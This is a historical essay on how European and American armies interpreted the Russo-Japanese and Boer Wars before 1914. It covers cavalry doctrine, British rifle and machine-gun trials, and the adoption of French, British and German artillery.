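Most British observers instead blamed cavalry's poor showing on the quality of the Russian and Japanese horsemen, or on the ground. Supporters of the charge added that the Cossacks, who made up much of the Russian cavalry, were really mounted infantry. In 1910 the writer Erskine Childers, who had fought in South Africa and wanted all cavalry to rely on the rifle, asked Hamilton about this. Hamilton replied that the war was extremely awkward for the men behind the 1907 manual, and that they had invented the mounted-infantry theory to explain it away.

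Hamilton was unfair to the cavalry officers. War Office reports had described the Cossacks as trained mainly to fight on foot since 1878, long before anyone needed an excuse for their failure in Manchuria. If the reports were right, the war had really tested mounted riflemen rather than the charge. The riflemen had done rather badly, and Childers had to argue hard to explain their failure away. The evidence was inconclusive, so the cavalry's senior officers held to what they already believed. But they kept up their men's shooting, and British troopers fought very well on foot in 1914, so the return of the lance probably did less harm than the argument about it might suggest.

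### France: sixteen notes and one moral

Between December 1905 and March 1907 the intelligence bureau of the French general staff condensed its observers' reports into sixteen studies of 8 to 26 pages each. Tachikawa has read them and defends their compilers. Half of the studies dealt with rifles, machine guns, artillery and ammunition. In the second study, the compilers recommended buying machine guns in large numbers, for attack as well as defence, although the staff had shown almost no interest in them two years earlier. In the third, they wanted every soldier to carry a tool, preferably a shovel, and quoted Napoleon in support.

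The compilers also tried to explain contradictions between observers. Colonel Lombard, the senior French officer with the Japanese, saw no harm in a headquarters well behind the line, but General Silvestre, his counterpart with the Russians, thought distance a serious handicap. The compilers devoted a supplement to the question and found that the two men disagreed because the Japanese were good with field telephones and the Russians were not.

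But in the sixteenth study, which drew the general lessons together, the compilers concluded that the war contained nothing new about handling troops and that the French staff college already taught it all. They wrote that the greatest lesson was that attack always brings victory while passive defence leads to defeat. Lombard may have influenced them with his report that morale was the secret of Japan's success and everything else was secondary. The compilers turned his explanation of one war into a general rule.

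Ferdinand Foch used the war in the same way. In a 1909 preface he warned that France could not simply copy lessons from a limited war fought so far from Europe, but he then declared that the war in Manchuria had confirmed the principles in his book. Tachikawa leaves open whether the studies strengthened Foch's school or the compilers adjusted their conclusion to suit it. Either way, the French army acted on this lesson. Supporters of all-out attack had argued for years with supporters of a more cautious plan, and after 1905 they could cite Japan's victory as evidence.

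General François de Négrier drew a nearly opposite lesson. He had argued after the Boer War that infantry could no longer attack in dense lines and should advance in small groups, using every fold in the ground, while other groups covered them with fire. The French infantry regulations of December 1904 adopted much of this approach. In 1906 he wrote in the *Revue des Deux Mondes*, a literary and political magazine, that Manchuria supported his case, and he wanted the cavalry to rely on firearms too. One opponent dismissed such views as acute "transvaalitis", an unhealthy fear of losses caught from the war in the Transvaal. The infantry regulations of April 1914 strongly emphasised the offensive.

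Uniforms are the clearest example of a lesson that was recorded but not applied. The compilers' seventh study described in detail how both armies had dulled everything that shone or stood out, down to buttons, badges and sabres. Yet French infantry went to war in August 1914 in blue coats and red trousers. This was because officers and politicians were fond of the uniform, not because of tactical theory, and a decision to replace it came too late.

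### Germany and the two official histories

In its account of the war, the German General Staff blamed Russia's defeat on regulations that relied on "obsolete shock tactics", with too few skirmishers and too little preparation by fire. It also described Russian staff officers who had trouble simply moving large bodies of troops. *Lessons from the East*, Brist's study of Russia's reforms, quotes these passages from Karl von Donat's English translation.

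These criticisms were of Russian methods, so a German officer could read them with some satisfaction. His own army's 1906 infantry regulations required attackers to win the firefight before closing with the enemy, and nobody doubted that German staff officers could move troops. He could conclude that an attack works if a competent army prepares it properly.

British historians wrote about the same battles for a different audience. The War Office produced a history that sold 10,000 copies. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on both the army and the navy, followed with a larger one that treated the fighting on land and at sea as a single campaign. Japan was an island power that had to ship its army to a continent, as Britain would, and the Russian fleet in the harbour was one reason Port Arthur was worth a siege. British readers could learn from these volumes how an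 army and a navy depend on each other, a sound lesson but one less useful to Germans. Although the German diagnosis flattered German infantry officers, a British one worried about crossing a field under fire would have found it more useful than these histories.

Germany changed its equipment in response to the war. The siege of Port Arthur had shown how hard it was to destroy wire and dugouts at close range, so from 1907 German engineers worked on a short-barrelled mortar to do this. By 1914 the army had a modest number of these mortars, and its enemies had almost nothing like them. German infantry tactics changed less. The 1906 regulations allowed for open order, but each corps commander trained his men largely as he liked, and in August 1914 some regiments still attacked in thick lines.

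### American doctors and engineers

The American observers had less precise instructions than the French, but they did more than any other country's observers to change how their own army worked, partly because the army put them in charge of teaching. John Morrison, an infantry officer, came back from Manchuria to teach tactics at Fort Leavenworth, the army's main school for officers, and was running much of the school by 1908. Joseph Kuhn, an engineer, took over its engineering courses in 1910.

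Medical officers had a strong reason to care about the war, because in Cuba in 1898 disease had wrecked an American army corps within weeks of its last battle. Charles Lynch, an army doctor with the Japanese, reported that the Japanese boiled their water, isolated infected men at once, and expected commanders to answer for soldiers lost to preventable illness. He estimated that they had a sixth as many cases of typhoid and dysentery as the Russians. Havard was impressed by the Russians as well. He counted 3 cases of typhoid and 48 of dysentery among more than 40,000 people when Port Arthur surrendered.

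The American admirers gave Japan too much credit. Beriberi, which comes from living on polished white rice, struck more than 200,000 Japanese soldiers and killed about 27,000. But Lynch's reports on infectious disease were sound, and American practice changed. At Leavenworth, Morrison replaced the written examination in hygiene with problems in which students had to plan a march while keeping the men healthy. Under the army's Field Service Regulations of 1905, medical inspectors reported sanitary defects to the commander. The 1910 regulations required the commander to correct them and gave the chief surgeon control over evacuating the wounded to the rear.

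Milloy probably oversimplifies in crediting the war with these reforms. John Van R. Hoff, who taught hygiene at Leavenworth before he went to Manchuria as an observer, had been demanding much the same changes since 1903, and the war strengthened his arguments.

Two American observers disagreed about whether Japanese or Russian trenches were wider. Kuhn reported that the Japanese trenches were wider, which made it easier to move along them and to climb out and attack. Walter Schuyler, who was with the Russians, reported that the Japanese trenches were narrower. The two men may well have looked at different places.

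Kuhn thought digging was as useful to the attacker as to the defender. Japanese soldiers dug as they advanced, and the units behind them improved the holes. Morrison, who had watched the same army at Liaoyang, said it believed it would lose fewer men by holding on than by going back. In a 1912 textbook written with his instructors, Kuhn argued that a thin entrenched line could hold a long front and free most of the army to manoeuvre. He also warned that too much digging too early would damage the men's offensive spirit. The Army School of the Line was still issuing the textbook, *Notes on field fortification* (1916), to its students four years later. Kuhn had noticed more about trenches than most observers, but he still thought of them mainly as a way to get the attack moving again.

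The Americans did not act on the lesson that would have cost money, which was to keep enough trained doctors for a war. Lynch had seen Japan do this, with reserve officers who practised regularly, and in 1909 another army doctor, Charles Mason, called for an American medical department built on the same principle. The army still had no such department when it entered the First World War. In 1912 the head of the field course for medical officers calculated that putting every major in the medical corps through the course would take fifteen years.

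### Russia after the defeat

The Russians could learn from their own experience of the war and did not need observers. Kuropatkin wrote a long critique, *The Russian Army and the Japanese War*, which a British officer translated. In 1906 N. P. Mikhnevich, the commandant of the staff academy, sent former students a questionnaire asking how well their education had prepared them for Manchuria. Most replied that it had not prepared them.

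Some of the Russian army's reforms were far-reaching. Brist reports that it retired 7,000 officers who were out of date or had failed in the war. Its thinkers also abandoned General Mikhail Dragomirov's doctrine that infantry should rely on the frontal rush, and made envelopment the preferred form of attack. They had good reason to, since the Japanese had spent a year outflanking Russian forces.

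In its enthusiasm for a new offensive doctrine, the Russian army neglected most of what its own soldiers had done well. Its entrenched infantry had inflicted heavy losses on the Japanese at Nanshan and Port Arthur, and could have taught Europe more than anyone about defence. The neglect is understandable, since Kuropatkin had stood on the defensive and lost. Brist cites the historian John Steinberg, who thinks that Russian officers as late as 1913 were learning to think offensively while still acting defensively.

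Politics undid other changes. Conservative generals had Mikhnevich removed from the academy after an inquiry found that its teaching needed only small adjustments. The Duma, the new parliament, helped bring down the council that was supposed to coordinate the army and navy. A new war minister took back control of the general staff, which had briefly been independent. The Tsar wanted battleships, which took money the army needed for artillery. Russia entered the war in 1914 with machine guns and good field guns but too few heavy guns, even though Japanese howitzers had battered Port Arthur ten years earlier.

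Observers saw and reported almost all of this evidence, except for what the Japanese managed to hide and what remained in Gerard's unprinted papers. France misinterpreted most of it. Germany interpreted it better but did not fully apply it in training. Britain's decisions did not reflect the cavalry evidence, and Russia failed both to make the necessary decisions and to supply the equipment. The American army adopted rules on hygiene and trained its soldiers in them.

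## Rifle and machine-gun trials in Britain, 1899–1914

The British army learned first-hand what modern rifles could do in the South African War of 1899–1902. Its opponents, the Boers, were farmers of mostly Dutch descent who governed two republics in the interior. They had German Mauser rifles, used cover well and shot better than British regulars, and Britain took nearly three years to beat them. Over the next twelve years the army changed its rifle, its targets and its way of teaching men to shoot. It also tested machine guns, and a few of its officers predicted much of what the guns would later do in France. Yet in 1914 a battalion of about a thousand men still had only two machine guns.

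### Volleys and single shots

Before the South African War, British soldiers learned to shoot individually but expected to fight in volleys, with the whole section firing together on command. They had to stay close together to hear the command, which made them an easy target. Once they spread out, as they soon did during the war, each man had to pick his own target and decide when to fire. Harlow (2019), in *Si Vis Pacem Para Bellum*, a thesis on British rifle training, argues that the 1898 regulations relied too much on the idea that marksmanship takes little practice to maintain.

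The Lee-Enfield rifle was also at fault. Its magazine held ten rounds, but soldiers had to load them one at a time, so the army kept the full magazine in reserve for emergencies. The Boers refilled their magazines quickly from clips. Some 25,000 Lee-Enfields also shot about eighteen inches to one side at 500 yards. Inspectors had tested these rifles before accepting them, but they had checked only that the shots landed close together, not that they landed where the rifle was aimed.

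Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief, complained in a 1902 order that officers treated shooting practice as an "irksome business". He wanted men to become reliable at short ranges before they tried long ones. That year's course dropped all volley practice. Recruits now fired at a head-and-shoulders target that appeared for four seconds, or at a figure moving at marching pace, and they learned to shoot from behind cover.

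In December 1902 the army adopted a shorter Lee-Enfield, which a soldier could load with five-round clips called chargers. It had ordered a thousand short rifles for trials against the long one, and the officer in charge said his staff had started with a bias towards the long barrel. Target shooters disliked the new rifle. Early in 1905 seven experienced shots compared it with their own long rifles at Bisley, the home of competitive shooting, and ranked it last. *The Times* printed their findings. A motion in the House of Lords to stop the infantry getting the rifle failed. Colonel R. J. Marker, advising the war secretary, replied that Bisley was no guide to war and that the rifle was for men who were not necessarily marksmen. He had a good case, because the army's trials had included quick shots at targets that moved or vanished, which is closer to what soldiers have to do.

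### Fifteen rounds a minute

The School of Musketry at Hythe trained the army's shooting instructors, tested weapons and reported annually on how well soldiers shot. Charles Monro became its chief instructor in 1901 and commanded it from 1903 to 1907. He had fought in South Africa, and he thought individual accuracy was only an elementary stage of training. He believed battles depended on directing the fire of many men at the right place, with some firing while others moved.

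The army revised its course almost every year until 1905. The fastest timed practices for trained soldiers changed like this:

| Year | Rounds | Seconds allowed | Rounds a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 7 | 60 | 7 |
| 1902 | 7 | 45 | 9 |
| 1903 | 7 | 35 | 12 |
| 1905 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 1909 | 15 | 60 | 15 |

A training appendix of 1905 already gave fifteen rounds a minute as the highest rate consistent with reasonable accuracy. Monro thought the average soldier could manage about ten, which may be why the 1905 practice was slower than the previous one. Instructors at Hythe could fire thirty or more.

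Pay caused a different problem, because soldiers earned more if they shot well and their own officers timed them. The School of Musketry at Hythe noted in 1906 that some units' scores looked suspicious, and in 1908 that company officers often could not enforce the time limits on their own men. The 1909 regulations therefore separated teaching from testing. Soldiers practised first, then fired a short test under supervisors from other units.

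Practice 22 of that test later became famous as the "Mad Minute". The soldier lay 300 yards from a target showing a dull brown head and shoulders, about a foot high, on a background chosen to match the local landscape. He began with five rounds in the rifle and had a minute to fire fifteen, so he had to reload twice from his pouch or bandolier.

In 1908 Hythe's commandant reported that British soldiers had a considerable advantage over foreign ones in rapid firing. The claim is somewhat suspect because officers were still timing their own men. The first results under outside supervision, in 1909, were poor, and many soldiers failed even the qualifying stage. Scores rose remarkably in 1910, and the commandant attributed this to far more practice in rapid loading throughout the year. This improvement is more convincing because it came under outside supervision. Some officers still suspected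 in 1911 that good shots were taking the test for bad ones, although the new commandant, Colonel W. N. Congreve, said he had never seen a case. Later scores are harder to compare because the army then lowered the maximum score for Practice 22 after complaints that it counted for too much.

Hythe had also tested whether fast shooting was worth the loss of accuracy. It set 100 marksmen against 150 average shots, and the average shots won. Norman McMahon, the chief instructor from 1905, took this as evidence that volume of fire mattered more than precision. Other officers disputed this, with some reason. The larger group had 50 percent more men, so it would win if each average shot hit just over two-thirds as often as a marksman. The trial showed only that the marksmen's accuracy did not make up for being outnumbered three to two.

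### One gun against forty-two rifles

The Maxim gun did badly in South Africa. At the Modder River in 1899 the Scots Guards pushed theirs forward, and a Boer pom-pom, a small automatic cannon, destroyed the guns in under five minutes. Maxims often jammed, they stood high on wheeled carriages, and the Boers gave them few good targets. According to Kenny (2017), in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, officers commonly thought afterwards that the gun was valuable against dense masses of men but useful only in defence when the enemy was in cover. A 1901 committee appointed to assess machine guns and pom-poms left out the machine guns and had to reconvene to consider them.

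Instructors at the army's musketry school in Bloemfontein tested the gun more seriously. During each course, they had one Maxim compete against a group of trained riflemen. *Machine-Gun Tactics* (Applin, 1910) gives the result for 21 September 1904, when R. V. K. Applin was teaching there. Two sergeants worked the gun and competed against 42 students, all first-class shots with five weeks of extra instruction. Each side had one minute to fire at a line of fifty figures, two paces apart and 1,000 yards away, without being told the range.

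| | Rounds fired | Hits | Hits per 100 rounds | Figures hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 rifles | 408 | 62 | 15 | 27 |
| One Maxim | 228 | 69 | 30 | 32 |

The gun fired slowly because the sergeants spent part of the minute firing short bursts to find the range.

Applin thought the conditions favoured the rifles, but 1,000 yards is a long range for a rifleman, and the army taught individual fire mainly at 600 yards or less. The students also fired only about ten rounds each. If they had reached the later standard of fifteen with the same accuracy, they would have scored about 96 hits and beaten the gun, although most men shoot worse when they hurry. An American trial of 1908 weakens the objection about range. Forty-two sharpshooters fired 750 rounds between them, and a Maxim fired the same number, with both totals divided between 600, 800 and 1,000 yards. The riflemen did not hurry and made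 429 hits, while the gun made 601 in a quarter of the time.

Applin concluded that one machine gun was worth at least fifty rifles. The German army put the figure at 120. These ratios depend heavily on the range and on how tired and frightened the riflemen are. Applin's argument about space was more useful. Fifty riflemen a pace apart take up about fifty yards, while a gun takes up about five feet. If a tenth of the riflemen fall, the line loses a tenth of its fire, but a gun can lose most of its crew and still fire as fast, because one man can work it. Riflemen can also keep up rapid fire for perhaps two minutes in battle before it becomes wild, whereas a machine gunner relies mostly on the mount for his aim.

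### The lighter Vickers

Applin criticised the carriage most sharply. The wheeled infantry version held the gun three and a half feet above the ground, and a crew could hide it only in defence. The newest tripod was much better, but it weighed 48 pounds and the gun about 60.

In March 1906 Vickers, Sons and Maxim offered the army a gun weighing 40½ pounds on a tripod weighing 28½. According to an official minute reproduced by vickersmg.blog, a website on the gun's history, the Small Arms Committee first asked the army's weapons inspectors and factory officials what they thought. One considered the gun a considerable improvement but preferred the army's own tripod, because the musketry school at Hythe wanted adjustable legs and the Vickers tripod allowed firing from only one height. Another could not say without a trial whether making the gun lighter had weakened it.

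The committee proposed a trial of 736 rounds. The testers would fire 86 rounds at a target 600 yards away to measure accuracy and spread, then 50 steeply downwards, then three bursts of 200 to measure the rate of fire. They would also measure the barrel's temperature, clean the gun and list anything that broke. This was a sensible way to test a gun, but it could not show how many guns a battalion needed.

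In 1908 the firm produced a slimmer version by turning part of the mechanism upside down. The army tried it and adopted it in November 1912, more than six and a half years after the first offer. Harlow attributes some of the delay to the army's work on a new rifle with a new cartridge, because the army did not want to buy a machine gun that would need different ammunition. In 1910 the Master General of the Ordnance, who was responsible for weapons, said that "no new machine gun is to be considered at present", and he changed his mind only in 1911. The new rifle was not ready when war broke out, and the army kept the old cartridge.

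### What Applin already knew

Applin explained his ideas to the Royal United Services Institution, a London forum for officers, in 1909, and published his manual the next year. At Bloemfontein he had tried firing over the heads of advancing troops, and judged it safe at ranges over 1,200 yards until the troops were within 200 yards of the target. He had also tried indirect fire over a hill, using a map, a compass and an instrument for measuring angles. He wanted crews to hide their guns and open fire by surprise, and he wanted the guns of several battalions to train together in peacetime and fight together under one officer who understood them. The British used versions of all these methods in the First World War.

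Some of his other judgments were worse, such as calling the machine gun essentially a cavalry weapon. Congreve, who chaired the lecture and strongly supported him, pointed out that he had said little about attacking an enemy's machine guns, a subject Congreve thought mattered more to most officers than handling their own. Attacking machine guns was the problem British infantry most needed to solve in 1915 and 1916.

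During manoeuvres, a young officer named Edward Spears commanded a cavalry brigade's six Maxim machine guns. He fired blanks at the brigade from a hill about 1,000 yards away and reported that he had destroyed it. His brigadier told him he lacked cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks. Kenny suggests, more charitably, that the brigadier expected his men to charge the guns as soon as they opened fire.

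The War Office received Applin's book coolly. He recalled in his memoirs that a general who had reviewed it for the Chief of the General Staff later told him the book was before its time and should go away for ten years. By Applin's account, the US Army bought most of the first edition.

### What McMahon asked for

McMahon wanted each battalion to have six machine guns instead of two, plus eight automatic rifles or light machine guns for the leading infantry to carry into an attack. He reasoned that an attacking line of ordinary riflemen would need about one man per yard to overwhelm the defenders, which would make it an excellent target for artillery. A few men with automatic weapons could produce the same fire from a thinner line. They would also need less training, and McMahon expected Britain to fight its next big war with half-trained volunteers.

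McMahon got neither. James Edmonds, the official historian of the war, wrote in the 1920s that the army had refused the six guns for financial reasons and had taught rapid rifle fire as a substitute. Many later writers repeated this, but it does not fit the dates, since fifteen rounds a minute was already the standard in 1905. Harlow also found no request for more guns in Hythe's annual reports, though McMahon may well have made his request elsewhere. Edmonds was right that machine guns and rapid rifle fire were connected, as McMahon wrote that the only alternative left was to make every soldier "a human machine gun".

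Money was probably not the main reason for refusing more machine guns. Kenny follows the historian Dominick Graham, who found that Sir William Nicholson, the Chief of the General Staff, had turned down a War Office finance official's offer of more guns. In 1908 the Financial Secretary indicated support for an increase, but the Master General of the Ordnance answered that two guns were enough. Cost did matter indirectly, because the navy took most of the defence money and the artillery got its new guns before the infantry's turn came in 1911.

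The stronger objection was that victory came from the bayonet or the fear of it, as Brigadier General Launcelot Kiggell of the General Staff argued in 1910. On this view, extra machine guns could help the infantry but would not be decisive. Kiggell claimed that the war in Manchuria had proved his argument beyond doubt, but British observers there had reported that machine guns were useful in attack as well as defence.

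Machine-gun crews were also poorly trained. Battalions had two guns on paper from 1905, though vickersmg.blog gives the date as 1909. Until 1910 the army kept one in store for mobilisation and did not let crews practise with it. Nicholson thought 3,500 rounds per gun were enough for a year's training, which is fourteen minutes of fire at a combat rate of 250 rounds a minute. Crews changed constantly, because battalions at home had to send men to India. Officers who watched these crews on manoeuvres had little reason to ask for more machine-gun crews.

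Harlow defends the refusal on the practical ground that a bigger order before the war might have achieved nothing, since even in wartime Vickers had delivered only 1,022 of the 1,792 guns due by July 1915. This seems too generous. The expeditionary force had six infantry divisions of twelve battalions each, so four more guns per battalion would have come to 288. Vickers delivered more than three times that number by July 1915, and an order placed in 1909 would have given it five years before the war to make them. The defence is stronger for light machine guns. The army tried 27 automatic rifles before 1914 and found none entirely satisfactory, and the Lewis gun, which eventually filled the role, came on the market only in 1912.

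### Germany's six guns

In 1914 the German army had six machine guns per regiment, not six per battalion as some accounts say. A regiment had three battalions, so this was two guns per battalion, the same as in Britain. Paul Cornish confirms in 1914-1918-online that all the main armies had machine guns on a similar scale, and thinks the Germans' skilful use of theirs created the myth that they had far more. Historians disagree about when German regiments received the six guns. Kenny says every infantry regiment had them by 1908, while Harlow says the funding came only in 1912.

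German machine guns formed a separate company under the regimental commander, while each British battalion kept its own two. If three battalions held a line and the enemy attacked the middle one, that battalion's two guns would fire perhaps 500 rounds a minute between them. A regimental commander who had placed all six guns to cover that ground could raise the total to about 1,500. The Germans also held yearly machine-gun competitions between regiments, which gave their gunners a reason to improve.

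Grouping the guns with one battalion leaves the other two without any. Brigadier General William Robertson, speaking for the Aldershot command at the 1910 staff conference, opposed permanent grouping because he thought chances to use the guns were brief and local. General Henry Rawlinson, who supported machine guns, made the stranger objection that the rattle of a single gun, which he valued for its effect on morale, was lost in the roar when eight fired together. Robertson's point was reasonable for a fast-moving battle. But the Germans could always lend guns to a battalion that needed them, whereas a British brigadier who wanted to mass his eight had to collect them from four colonels and use crews that seldom trained together.

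British riflemen fought very well in the autumn of 1914, but their skill took months of daily practice. By the end of the year the army had lost more than 95,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and new recruits could not quickly replace them. McMahon, by then a brigadier general, was killed that November.

The army followed through on the evidence about rifles at every step, from seeing it to training soldiers. Officers also saw and reported the evidence about machine guns, and the trials were sound enough to act on, but the process stalled at equipping because senior officers turned down guns that the army could probably have had. Applin's plan to group the existing guns needed no new equipment, but it failed at the decision step.

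## Indirect fire and heavy guns: how three armies chose their artillery

Governments that hesitated over machine guns spent heavily on artillery. Britain spent over £4 million on new field guns, its army's largest re-equipment until then, and Germany spent several hundred million marks. Artillery was the right priority, since the French army later estimated that it had caused 67 per cent of French casualties in the First World War. By about 1908 most of the large armies had quick-firing field guns. They still had to decide whether to fire them from concealed positions, and whether an army on the move also needed heavier artillery.

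A field gun fires a fairly light shell on a flat path. It is very good at hitting men in the open and poor at hitting men in a trench. A howitzer has a shorter barrel and lobs a heavier shell steeply, so that it drops behind a bank or through a roof. The three armies went to war with these weapons:

| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field gun | 18-pounder (84 mm) | 75 mm | 77 mm |
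| Light field howitzer | 4.5-inch (114 mm) | none | 105 mm |
| Main modern heavy weapon in the field | 60-pounder gun, four to a division | 155 mm howitzer, 104 in all | 150 mm howitzer, usually sixteen to an active corps |

### Hitting a target the gunners cannot see

Suppose a battery stands behind a hill. Its commander climbs to where he can see the enemy and chooses an aiming point, such as a church tower, that the gunners can see too. He measures with a telescope mounted on a graduated circle, finds that the target lies 40 degrees to the right of the tower, and sends this angle to the guns. Each gunner has a sight that turns independently of the barrel. He sets it 40 degrees to the left of the barrel and swings the gun until the tower appears in the eyepiece, which points the barrel at the target even though he cannot see it.

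The commander and the guns are in different places, so the angle between the tower and the target is slightly different from each position. The commander corrects for this on a plotting board, a scale drawing of the positions. He also estimates the range, and the gunners raise the barrel to match it, using a quadrant, a kind of spirit level.

The first shell will probably miss. If it lands 50 metres to the left at a range of 3,000 metres, the commander orders the guns about one degree to the right. If it falls short, he adds 200 metres, and if the next one lands beyond the target, he tries a range halfway between the two. German gunners of the 1890s began firing in earnest once they had the target between two shots 100 metres apart, because shrapnel bullets covered a strip about that deep. The commander sends these corrections by telephone, flag or shouting.

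Indirect fire worked much better with quick-firing guns, because they kept their aim between shots. It required panoramic sights, telephones and miles of wire. The Field Artillery Journal (1915), an American periodical that printed translations of German articles on the subject, describes German batteries' observation wagon, which carried a ladder for the commander to climb. Officers had to learn to do the geometry quickly. In the Kaiser's annual shooting competitions, good heavy batteries took 17 or 18 minutes to get into position and aim. Infantry walking at 100 metres a minute would cover more than a mile in that time.

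Moving troops are hard to hit with indirect fire. If a correction takes a minute to reach the guns, men who were in the middle of a 100-metre bracket will have walked out of it. A gunner who can see them follows them with his sight. Officers who wanted their guns in the open were right about this, and it was their best argument.

### Britain: good guns in the wrong place

After the Boers' French and German guns embarrassed the Royal Artillery in South Africa, the War Office set up a committee in 1901 under Major-General George Marshall to choose new guns. Its first report stressed lightness and left open whether the guns should absorb their own recoil. When Sir Henry Brackenbury, the Director-General of Ordnance, pressed him for a clear answer, Marshall accepted a recoil-absorbing mechanism despite its weight, because nothing else would give a high rate of fire. The resulting 18-pounder fired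 up to twenty rounds a minute. According to *The Field Artillery Revolution and the European Military Balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson 2018), the army had re-equipped its home divisions by 1906 and added a light howitzer in 1908, and the new artillery impressed German observers.

British gunners therefore had suitable weapons for indirect fire, and their observers in Manchuria had seen concealed batteries in action. But senior gunners, including Colonel E. S. May, overruled the younger officers on indirect fire. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the senior gunners scorned it as a less honourable way to fight. Jonathan Bailey writes that another colonel, John Headlam, played a key part in preventing its adoption.

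On 26 August 1914 Headlam, by then a brigadier general, commanded the artillery of the 5th Division at Le Cateau in northern France. General Horace Smith-Dorrien's corps was retreating from Mons and had turned to fight on a low ridge. According to Bailey, Headlam put his guns in exposed positions between 50 and 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders thought their positions untenable and moved their guns under cover, but Headlam immediately ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment, Bailey writes, the British had lost the battle. The corps left behind 38 guns, about a sixth of its total.

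Other accounts differ on the distance. Jonathan Boff, in the British Journal for Military History (2019), puts the nearest guns 200 to 400 yards behind the infantry. He relies on the war diary of Headlam's own 5th Division artillery headquarters and on a 1919 study by a gunner who had interviewed survivors. At Bailey's distance, shells that passed just over the infantry would hit the guns, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. At 400 yards, the Germans would have had to aim at the guns separately. But many of the guns stood on slopes facing the enemy, where they were easy to see, while the German guns fired from concealment.

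Headlam can be partly defended. He had served with distinction in South Africa, he was wounded at Le Cateau, and he was one of several senior officers who held these views. The ground also limited him. The blog Roads to the Great War (2019) explains that a flat-firing gun cannot easily shoot over a hill in front of it, so the Allies had to put their guns either on forward slopes or well to the rear, where it was hard to keep in touch with an observer. The corps had little time to lay wire or look for better positions. Le Cateau was not a plain defeat either. Smith-Dorrien got his men away that afternoon, and one historian whom Boff quotes ranked the battle among the British army's most splendid feats of the war.

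This defence works better for the choice of position than for the order to the two batteries, because their commanders had found covered positions and were ready to use them. It may be worth losing some guns to keep the infantry steady when a division is retreating, but the artillery had not trained seriously in firing from cover, so Headlam could not properly compare the two options.

Headlam later wrote the official history of the Royal Artillery for the years up to 1914. Bailey complains that Headlam does not examine why the artillery failed to adopt indirect fire, and says only that the method was impractical before the war. Headlam's claim had some basis, because even the German army was badly short of telephones and wire in 1914. But the German artillery had been practising indirect fire with live shells for years. The method was impractical for the British largely because their senior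 gunners had not wanted it. Headlam had been one of those gunners, but readers would not learn that from his history.

### France: the best field gun in Europe

The French 75 mm gun grew out of an idea by a German engineer, Konrad Haussner. While at Krupp, Germany's largest arms firm, he realized that a gun barrel would be easier to brake if it slid back a long way on its carriage. His superiors doubted it. He patented the idea in Germany and France but did not pay the French fees, and in January 1892 the patent reached the director of French artillery. French officers then redesigned the mechanism almost completely. They kept it so secret that in 1896 Germany spent 140 million marks on a new field gun without such a mechanism.

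The French 75 mm gun deserved its reputation. Inexperienced crews could work it, it had a steel shield, and its sights stayed steady during recoil. Its designers also intended it for indirect fire, which French gunners had pioneered.

The French army gave its gunners little training in indirect fire. Krause's study of French artillery, in the same journal issue as Boff's article, describes the regulations of 1903, which deal at length with gymnastics and the correct way to march. They were written for ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 metres, with the observer close beside the guns, and give little help with shooting from behind a slope. French officers also noted that the Russian artillery had shot badly from covered positions in Manchuria, and took this as a reason to put guns on hilltops. Each battery had only 500 metres of telephone wire, which was enough for a commander to reach the crest in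 front of him but not to put an observer forward with the infantry.

The larger French mistake was neglecting howitzers. The 75 was so good that officers kept trying to use it for other jobs. In 1909 the French parliament voted money to match the growing German artillery, and the army spent it on 159 more batteries of 75s. In August 1911, during the Agadir crisis over Morocco, members of the army's senior council learned that the German field gun was now about as good as theirs and more numerous, and that German howitzers and heavy guns could silence the 75s. General Augustin Dubail wanted a light howitzer and heavy field artillery, and the council agreed. General Frédéric-Georges Herr came back from the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and reported how much heavy guns mattered.

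Hippolyte Langlois, whose ideas had shaped the 75, came close to the same conclusion. In a book on the Russo-Turkish and South African wars, he described several lines of trenches, one behind another, as "invulnerable against artillery". He left out the reason French artillery could not wreck them, which was that France had so few guns heavy enough. Krause notes that saying so would have been awkward while everyone admired the 75.

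The French army was due to get a light howitzer at a cost of 80 million francs over several years. The legislature cancelled it and chose the Malandrin disc, a small attachment that made a 75 mm shell drop more steeply. The disc would cost 500,000 francs and take a few weeks. The army also tried a smaller propelling charge, which cut the 75 mm gun's range from 6,500 metres to between 2,000 and 4,000.

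German gunners had faced the same choice in the 1890s. They considered firing field guns with reduced charges, but rejected the idea because it reduced range and effect too much. They also tried high-explosive shell from the ordinary field gun against men under cover, with poor results. A steeper path could not make up for the small size of the shell. The 75's high-explosive shell weighed a little over 5 kilograms, and the Germans had found that they needed a 40-kilogram shell to break into a well-covered trench.

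Stevenson calls the Malandrin disc worse than useless in the war, because it made shells fall short on French troops. Krause, who is less certain, found only one definite use, in an attack on the village of Chantecler in 1915, where nobody could tell its effects from those of other shells. If the disc had worked well, its users would probably have left more evidence of its use.

Money only partly explains the French army's choices. The extra 75s of 1909 cost 59 million francs at first and 14.5 million a year afterwards. By 1914 the total was well over the price of the howitzer. Parliament would pay for guns the army was sure it wanted, but the army was unsure about heavy guns. One war minister ordered 220 long-range 105 mm guns, and his successor cut the order to 36, which were not ready until September 1914. The President of the artillery's technical committee still thought the 75 at least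 the equal of any other light field gun. That was arguable, but the critics were asking for a different kind of weapon.

Joseph Joffre, who became chief of the general staff in 1911, later blamed stingy politicians and perfectionist technicians. But in January 1914 he had reported that mobile artillery that used the ground well would rarely need a long-range gun. On 14 July the head of French military intelligence told the German attaché, apparently thinking it was common knowledge, that the 155 mm howitzers were useless and the other heavy guns were outdated or not yet in service. The army went to war with 308 heavy pieces, about a third of them modern. Most of the old ones fired only one shot a minute.

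French officers had sensible reasons for doubting heavy guns. They expected a war of movement and wondered how horses could haul the guns and their ammunition fast enough. They also saw little use in a range of 10 kilometres when observers could seldom see beyond four. At the Marne in September 1914, the German heavy artillery did outrun its supplies, and the French 75s helped to save France on open ground. But a few weeks earlier, in the wooded hills of Lorraine and the Ardennes, German howitzers had done terrible damage. The 75s could not reply properly there, and the French army had almost no other artillery that could.

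### Germany: forts, trenches and shooting trials

The German army's field gun of 1896 was obsolete almost as soon as it arrived. Krupp and the army's testing commission had both examined long-recoil designs and judged them unready. From 1904 Germany rebuilt the gun with a proper recoil system, at a cost of about 300 million marks. It kept the old barrels to save money, so the rebuilt gun had a kilometre less range than the French 75. The field gun fits the argument in Brose's *The Kaiser's Army* (2001) that years of resistance to new technology seriously weakened the German army in the First World War.

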